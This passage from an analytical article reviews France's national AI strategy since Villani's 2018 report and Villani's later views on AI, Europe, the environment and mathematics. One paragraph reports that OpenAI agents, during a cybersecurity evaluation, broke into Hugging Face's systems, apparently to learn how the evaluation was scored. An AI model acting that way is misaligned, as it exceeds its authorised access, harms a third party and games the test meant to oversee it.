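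The Cour des comptes criticises the debate for focusing on hosting. In its view, nobody weighed the medical and economic benefits against the actual risk, or compared the hub with other sensitive data already on foreign clouds. This is a fair criticism of the delay. But patients cannot take back a disclosed medical record, and Villani's own case for data sharing depended on people trusting the system. A European host from the start might have offered weaker tools, but it would have removed the main objection. Instead, France had a foreign host and an incomplete database for years.

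In July 2025 the government launched a tender for a sovereign host for the copy of the main database, with an opening announced for summer 2026. That announcement does not show that the data has moved, and the government had already missed an earlier date. Hospitals face a similar problem with their own data warehouses, in which the state has invested €75 million. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reports that in November 2026 the audit court recognised progress there but found the work on sovereignty incomplete.

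### Influence in Europe and beyond

The European Commission published its first AI strategy on 25 April 2018, less than four weeks after Macron's speech. It combined investment, preparation for changes in work, and an ethical and legal framework, much as Villani's report had. The report probably had little influence on the strategy, since the Commission must already have been drafting it. The Coordinated Plan of December 2018 asked every member state to adopt a national strategy. France had one by then, but so did Finland, which had started in 2017.

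French influence is easier to trace in particular projects. According to the Cour des comptes, Jean Zay's combination of computing power, research projects and support engineers inspired the EU's later "AI Factories". In 2024 France started an alliance for language technologies that now includes 25 member states. The court also suggests more broadly that France played some part in the acceleration of EU policy in 2025, but that claim is too vague to test. It also comes from a French institution, although one with no stake in the programme.

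Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI out of their G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019 to provide governments with expertise on trustworthy AI, work, data governance and innovation. Macron had called for something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which regularly assesses a whole field of science. The partnership instead mostly ran its own projects, and it has since partnered with the OECD. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of a 2023 summit in Britain, is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment.

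France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which drew representatives from more than 100 countries. Its themes included public-interest AI, trust and the future of work, and participants launched a coalition on AI's environmental impact and a foundation for public-interest AI. The agenda resembles Villani's, but by 2025 many governments and organisations shared these concerns. About sixty countries adopted the main declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. France also announced €109 billion of private investment, mostly for data centres. One of the largest projects, a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France, is a joint venture partly owned by an Emirati investment fund.

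### How the audit court classified Villani's recommendations

In its November 2025 report, the Cour des comptes checked what had become of Villani's proposals. It sorted the recommendations into three classes: largely carried out in the first phase, largely carried out in the second, and mostly still to do, even if some work had begun. About a third were still mostly to do in 2025. That is the only share the court states, because it shows the breakdown for data, research, work, ecology, ethics and inclusion only in a bar chart without printed percentages.

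That third is a rough measure. The court based the classification on Villani's report and on information from the national AI coordinator, who was responsible for the strategy and had an interest in a favourable result. The method gives a small administrative change the same weight as a new supercomputer. It also records only whether the state acted, not whether the action worked or whether Villani's report caused it. By this standard the Health Data Hub could count as carried out, despite its missing database. The chart also has no column for Villani's chapters on health, education, transport and defence.

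The evidence is also uneven, because the court had examined the research strand in depth in 2023 but no comparable evaluation existed for defence, public administration or business. The government began the second phase without a general evaluation of the first, and the third without a thorough evaluation of either.

### The second phase and its weak results

The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for it, then cut this to €1.06 billion. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. Total spending since 2018 depends on what is counted. The government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), claims that more than €2.5 billion has been invested in research and technology. By the court's figures, about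 €2.1 billion had been committed to the strategy itself by mid-2025, and much of that had not yet been paid.

Support for business adoption received €10 million, or 1% of the second-phase budget. It paid for IA Booster, a programme that helps small and medium-sized companies find uses for AI. About 700 companies had a paid assessment, and about 120 of them then drew up a plan. A fourth stage, which would have helped companies try their chosen system, never started because it wasn't funded. An earlier programme had run competitions in Villani's four priority sectors, but the sponsoring organisations adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten.

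*L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), found that small and medium-sized companies' use of AI almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, though 32% had no plans to use it soon. Since the state's own programme reached so few of these companies, cheap and easily available generative tools are more likely than the strategy to explain the increase.

Training did worse than research in both phases. The state cancelled a €77 million programme on digital technology in education after more than two years of preparation. The second phase funded specialist courses, and the clusters aim to train over 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from about 39,000 in 2023. But the Cour des comptes found that schools, most university courses and adult education had not adapted. Villani had treated retraining as a condition for a fair transition, so this is one of the more serious gaps.

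The strategy provided no money for AI in public administration from 2023 onwards. The state also made very little use of public purchasing, which Villani had seen as the way to give French AI companies their first customers. The government's digital department preferred to build its own tools, and one of them, an assistant for staff at public service counters, gave poor answers and did not trace its sources well. In a report by government inspectorates, Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimate that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI on their own, without official rules.

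The court's praise for the second phase concerns supply. At the beginning of 2023, France had one company working on generative models, and about ten more emerged within months. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021. France also rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index from one edition to the next. But by then the state had paid out only a small part of the second-phase money, so the strategy can explain little of that rise.

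### Early critics and what the results say

Many critics in 2018 thought €1.5 billion was far too little to matter. The deputy Antoine Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government in July 2026, makes a similar comparison with the $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. No French budget could match that, and public money for doctorates and computers serves a different purpose from private investment in products. A fairer test is whether public spending attracts private money. French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, a large sum for France but too little to pay for many attempts at a leading general-purpose model. The size of the American market also does not excuse the state's failure to commit all the money it had promised.

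Research and defence took three quarters of first-phase commitments, so the budget does not bear out Antoine Petit's fear that France would specialise in AI ethics. The state financed laboratories and start-ups but did little to help ordinary companies use what they produced. Petit's worry about business was therefore more justified, though the cause was this lack of help rather than an excess of ethics.

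Another objection is that the plan relied too much on the state's ability to coordinate. More than twenty bodies had a direct role in the first phase, while the national coordinator had essentially one deputy. Defenders can point to early 2023, when the coordinator met founders of generative AI companies, often before they had chosen to set up in France, and quickly redirected funds to the field. That success depended on a small team with good contacts, which the court wants to replace with a larger office that has real authority.

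### The 2024 commission and the third phase

After ChatGPT's release, the government asked a commission to rethink the strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led the commission, which delivered its report in March 2024. OPECST credited Villani with first formulating the strategy and described the commission's task as adapting it.

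The commission kept Villani's main priorities of research, computing power, access to data and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Its proposed "AI exception" for public research, which would loosen administrative rules to attract talent, was close to his original idea for the institutes and shows how little of that idea France had carried out. The commission proposed spending on a new scale, about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, and made generative AI central. It was also more willing than Villani to relax controls on personal data. On processors, it advised looking for segments where France could have an advantage rather than chasing the leaders, which partly answers Villani's question of how much autonomy was worth pursuing.

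The third phase, announced in February 2025, adopted several of these priorities but not the commission's budget. A plan launched in July 2025 aims to raise the share of small and medium-sized companies using AI from 13% to 80% by 2030. In November, the Cour des comptes found that the sums announced for the third phase were far below those of the first two. It made ten recommendations, including a secretariat for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025, a proper evaluation of past programmes, and a new strategy by February 2026.

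The government's response in 2026 has been partial. It announced another €655 million in June, according to Valentin, who sits with the right-wing group UDR. He also reports that the post of national coordinator was empty from July 2025 to March 2026. He cites the court as his source, but its report came out before the vacancy ended. The new appointment suggests the government kept the office the court wanted to replace. In April, Michallet and Garnier still described public purchasing as too timid.

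The government has also promised all public employees a single "sovereign" AI assistant by the end of 2026, which would address the court's call for faster adoption in the administration. Valentin noted that the government had not said where it would host the assistant, and asked whether a tool on non-sovereign infrastructure could be called sovereign.

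## Villani on AI since the report

### Health data and other work in parliament

Villani stayed in parliament for four years after delivering the report. He had been first vice-president of OPECST since 2017 and became its president in 2020. Much of his work on AI there concerned health data, where the government was already acting on one of his proposals. A bill to create the Health Data Hub was before parliament when OPECST held a public hearing on health data in February 2019.

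Villani and Longuet (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle et les données de santé*, concluded that the greatest risk was for France not to open up to AI. They also feared that hospitals would come to use foreign algorithms that French rules did not govern. Villani and Gérard Longuet, a senator who was the office's president at the time, disagreed with the government about how to run the new platform. The bill made it a public interest group, a legal form in which many bodies share control, and they thought this would cause repeated deadlock. They preferred a company with a flexible constitution and a public majority, which could more easily hire the engineers whom private firms were recruiting. Parliament kept the public interest group.

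Villani and Longuet wanted the law to guarantee public control of the platform, but their recommendations did not cover where it should store its data. The omission mattered because using Microsoft's cloud delayed the Health Data Hub for years, even though the state controlled it.

Villani also discussed AI and health with the bioethics mission of the Assemblée nationale, and he spoke at OPECST's hearing with the national coordinator of the AI strategy, recorded in *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès* (2019). He left parliament in 2022 and now teaches at the universities of Lyon and Rennes. In 2023 he took part in a citizens' convention on AI in Montpellier, described in *Cédric Villani visits CINES*, a note from the local research laboratory LIRMM. The convention brought together about forty residents, a small version of the public debate he had called for in 2018. In a 2024 debate with the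 essayist Gaspard Koenig, he said inequality and the ecological crisis were more pressing concerns than AI, according to the trade publication ActuIA.

### A definition that includes buzz

Villani returned to the definition of AI in *L'IA rend fou*, a joint interview with the mathematician Loucas Pillaud-Vivien that the French magazine Regards published on 29 July 2026. He recalled that while working on the 2018 report, he had settled on a "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for humans. He admitted that this was vague, since it does not specify who "one" is. He has since added a second condition, that the technique must attract "buzz".

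The addition is partly a joke, but it explains why the meaning of "AI" changes over time. Route planning and chess programs once counted as AI, but few people call them that now that they are ordinary. Villani concludes that AI is a political and social object as well as a technical one. His definition would not work in a law, because a bank's credit-scoring program may attract no attention, and such programs were a particular concern of the 2018 report. The EU's AI Act instead defines an AI system mainly by how it works, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions.

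### Is a program "nothing but a formula"?

In the same Regards interview, Villani objected to applying the word "think" to these systems. He said that a program doesn't want, seek or desire anything, and remains a formula. He explains this more fully in CDscope's *L'IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète*, an interview for the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. He says there that ChatGPT has no consciousness or will and is simply a function in the mathematical sense. The interview is undated, but he mentions the French AI company Mistral, so it dates from 2023 or later.

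A language model is a function whose parameters turn an input text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program draws one of these pieces at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same text always gives the same probabilities, and the model computes nothing between questions. A person goes on thinking even when nobody has asked anything, and Villani considers this the essential difference. His view also has a practical advantage, because saying that a program "decided" to refuse a loan draws attention away from the company that trained it and the bank that used it.

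But being a formula does not settle whether a system has intentions. Equations might in principle describe a brain too, and nobody would conclude from this that the person has no intentions. The contrast with a machine that waits for questions has also weakened since developers began turning models into agents. An agent is a model run in a loop, where its output runs a command on a computer and the result becomes part of its next input. It can also save notes for later. Each step still calculates a function, but the whole system has a history and can work on a task for hours without a new question.

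The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so is the best practical way to predict its behaviour. In this sense, an agent can have goals without being conscious. Villani uses a stricter sense, which requires will and lived experience, so the dispute is partly about words. The dispute is also separate from what a system can do and whether it can cause harm, as two events of 2026 show.

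Gastineau (2026), in *Maths et IA*, recounts that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found "with Claude", the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of x. Villani had told CDscope that ChatGPT uses statistical tools and a body of texts to return a suitable answer. That may still be how a model works, but it gives a poor idea of what a model can achieve, since no body of texts contained this proof. The proof does not show that Claude wanted anything, because its validity does not depend on whether its author had a purpose.

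The other event was a break-in in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Villani could reasonably treat "motive" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that training had produced, but even on that reading, the agents broke into a real company's systems.

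Villani's account of the dangers does not cover such a case. In CDscope he puts people's domination of other people first, then dependence on a tool that a few people might control or hackers might take over. Both harms come from someone's ambition or from users' habits, whereas the agents at Hugging Face did something their operator apparently had not ordered. Villani's best reply is that OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tools and was responsible for containing them. California took a similar position in November, when it sued the company for inadequate safeguards. His claim is therefore a good guide to who should answer for the damage, but it provides no reassurance about the danger, because an operator has to prevent an attack whether or not the attacker "wants" anything.

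### Productivity and the arms race

Villani accepts that language models have profoundly changed programming. He told Regards that even very experienced programmers are impressed, and that less skilled ones can now build things that used to be far beyond them. He is less sure that companies save time overall, because they must also test the code, correct errors and check that the product meets its purpose. He recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Experts still disagree about what caused this discrepancy.

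One possible cause is an arms race, in which companies with the same tools may each spend more just to keep their place. Villani's example is cybersecurity, where AI helps both attackers and defenders. The argument is convincing for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as in advertising or lawsuits. It applies less well to a medical diagnosis, which is worth as much to the patient when every other hospital can make it too. The overall effect depends on how much of the economy consists of such contests, which Villani does not estimate.

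He sees the same logic between states. In Off Investigation's *L'IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis* (2026), an interview from September, he said that Chinese companies have to raise productivity by 30% with AI. He added that Silicon Valley has adopted "9-9-6", working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, to prove that the productive revolution is under way. The schedule first became known in Chinese technology companies. Long hours make it harder to tell how much of any extra output comes from AI, but they do not show that the tools fail, since people also work hard when a new technology promises large rewards.

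### Europe's lag and the environment

Villani's argument about sovereignty has changed little since 2018. *Building a Europe of artificial intelligence*, the abstract of a talk he gave at the Collège de France as a deputy, attributes Europe's difficulties largely to its cultural and political fragmentation. In the CDscope interview, he says that Europe is well placed in research but behind as an industrial power, and he calls for a determined industrial policy. He praises Mistral for its well-built models and its designers' awareness of the need to limit resource use.

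He says AI relies on infrastructure for telecommunications, data storage and fast computing, and describes Europe as very dependent on the United States and Asia for the first two. Europe also depends on them for fast computing. American companies design most of the processors used to train large models, and factories in Asia make them. A Dutch company, ASML, supplies essential machines to those factories, which gives Europe some bargaining power but no processors of its own. As in 2018, Villani gives too little weight to Europe's dependence on foreign processors.

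The 2018 report treated the environment as a sector that AI could help if the state opened enough data. Villani now calls AI's environmental impact disastrous and says that the harms far outweigh the benefits. He counts the energy, water and raw materials AI uses, but also its indirect effects. AI, he says, serves polluting industries, encourages consumption and attracts capital that could have gone to green investments. He gives no figures for these, and the indirect effects would be hard to measure. He still expects AI to help with weather forecasting, energy efficiency and counting animal populations, if people want to use it that way.

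### Regulation and existential risk

Villani's most concrete regulatory proposal since the report came from his work with Longuet in 2019. Under it, the ethics committee he had proposed in 2018 would set principles for AI in advance, and the CNIL would examine individual projects. He speaks about generative AI in more general terms. He told CDscope that struggles to control markets, advertising and access to political power are centuries old, and that governments have responded with regulation and antitrust laws. He thinks the American authorities have not done the same for AI because they seek world domination and are in an economic war with China.

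That explanation describes a real obstacle, since a government that fears losing a race is reluctant to slow its own companies. It also implies that European rules alone cannot restrain American developers in the United States. Villani does not propose an agreement between the rivals. A search found no explicit statements by him on the AI Act or on a pause in AI development.

Villani remains as sceptical about existential risk as he was in 2018. He says technology leaders claim one day that AI will destroy humanity and the next that it will turn people into gods, and he sees both claims as ways of attracting buzz and money. Some executives do profit from such talk, which is a reason to distrust their word. But their profit isn't evidence of whether the danger exists, and researchers with no product to sell share the concern. Villani himself says that nobody knows where this "mad adventure"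 will lead, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing the worst outcomes because of who predicts them.

Villani thinks the immediate danger is a loss of motivation. He criticises experts who tell young people not to bother studying, arguing that people who think less are easier to manipulate. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ivan Illich between "convivial" tools, which make their users better, and tools that dominate them. A model is a convivial tool for a student who asks it to criticise a finished essay, but it dominates a student who submits an essay it wrote. In the July interview he added that AI could take away the pleasure of understanding, which he called a deep human joy.

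### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Within weeks this had become a pressing question in his own profession. In early September OpenAI promised a major advance on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are close to the equations for gases in Villani's prize-winning work. Gastineau reports that Villani spoke of an "end of history" atmosphere.

On 11 September Villani and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published with the full list of names in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They argue that famous problems serve as landmarks because solving them has usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify these ideas until students can learn them from a textbook. If a company rushes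 out a solution without isolating its methods or citing earlier work, the problem is solved but mathematicians gain much less understanding from it. The signatories want mathematicians, companies and society to address this urgently, but they do not ask for a law or a pause.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have always changed. Humans wrote the classification of finite simple groups over decades and thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a good answer to the charge that such proofs are useless, but a weaker one to the concern about training, because the people who wrote the classification learned their trade by writing it. The medallists were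 not unanimous either. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the British medallist Tim Gowers explains his refusal, though he begins by recalling how much he learned as a boy from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model that the public could not use (Lausson, 2026, *« Si un humain avait fait ça, ce serait la médaille Fields »*). Villani's next known statement came in an interview with Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel. He warned that AI could replace mathematicians and acknowledged that scientists had been naive (Dufeigneux, 2026, *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd'hui Cedric Villani*). The article appeared on 1 November, almost three weeks before the announcement of the Riemann proof. Villani had made a similar admission in the 2018 report,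 where he wrote that he underestimated AI in the 1990s.

The warning is compatible with his claim that a program is only a formula, since a program could replace mathematicians at solving problems without wanting anything. It is harder to reconcile with the report's advice that schools should build their teaching around creativity as a distinctly human skill. Whether mathematicians lose their jobs will depend largely on what universities and governments pay them for. Machines may soon be a cheaper way to get problems solved, but if these institutions pay for people who understand mathematics and can teach it, the new proofs create work. The Riemann proof, for example, establishes every theorem that mathematicians had derived by assuming the hypothesis, but someone still has to extract the proof's ideas and explain them.

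### From information to courage

Public Sénat's *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique* (2026), the programme page for the same interview, describes a broader change in his thinking. Early in his political career, he was convinced that politicians mainly needed better scientific information to make good decisions, but he now puts political courage first.

This is a claim about politics in general, but the history of the French AI strategy gives it some support. Ministers had enough information about the Health Data Hub's host when they missed their own deadline for replacing it, though they also needed a European supplier that could do the job. Public purchasing is a clearer case, because more scientific information would not have removed officials' fear of being held liable for buying an untried product. With the legal protection Villani proposed in 2018, they would have needed less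 courage to buy from a young company.
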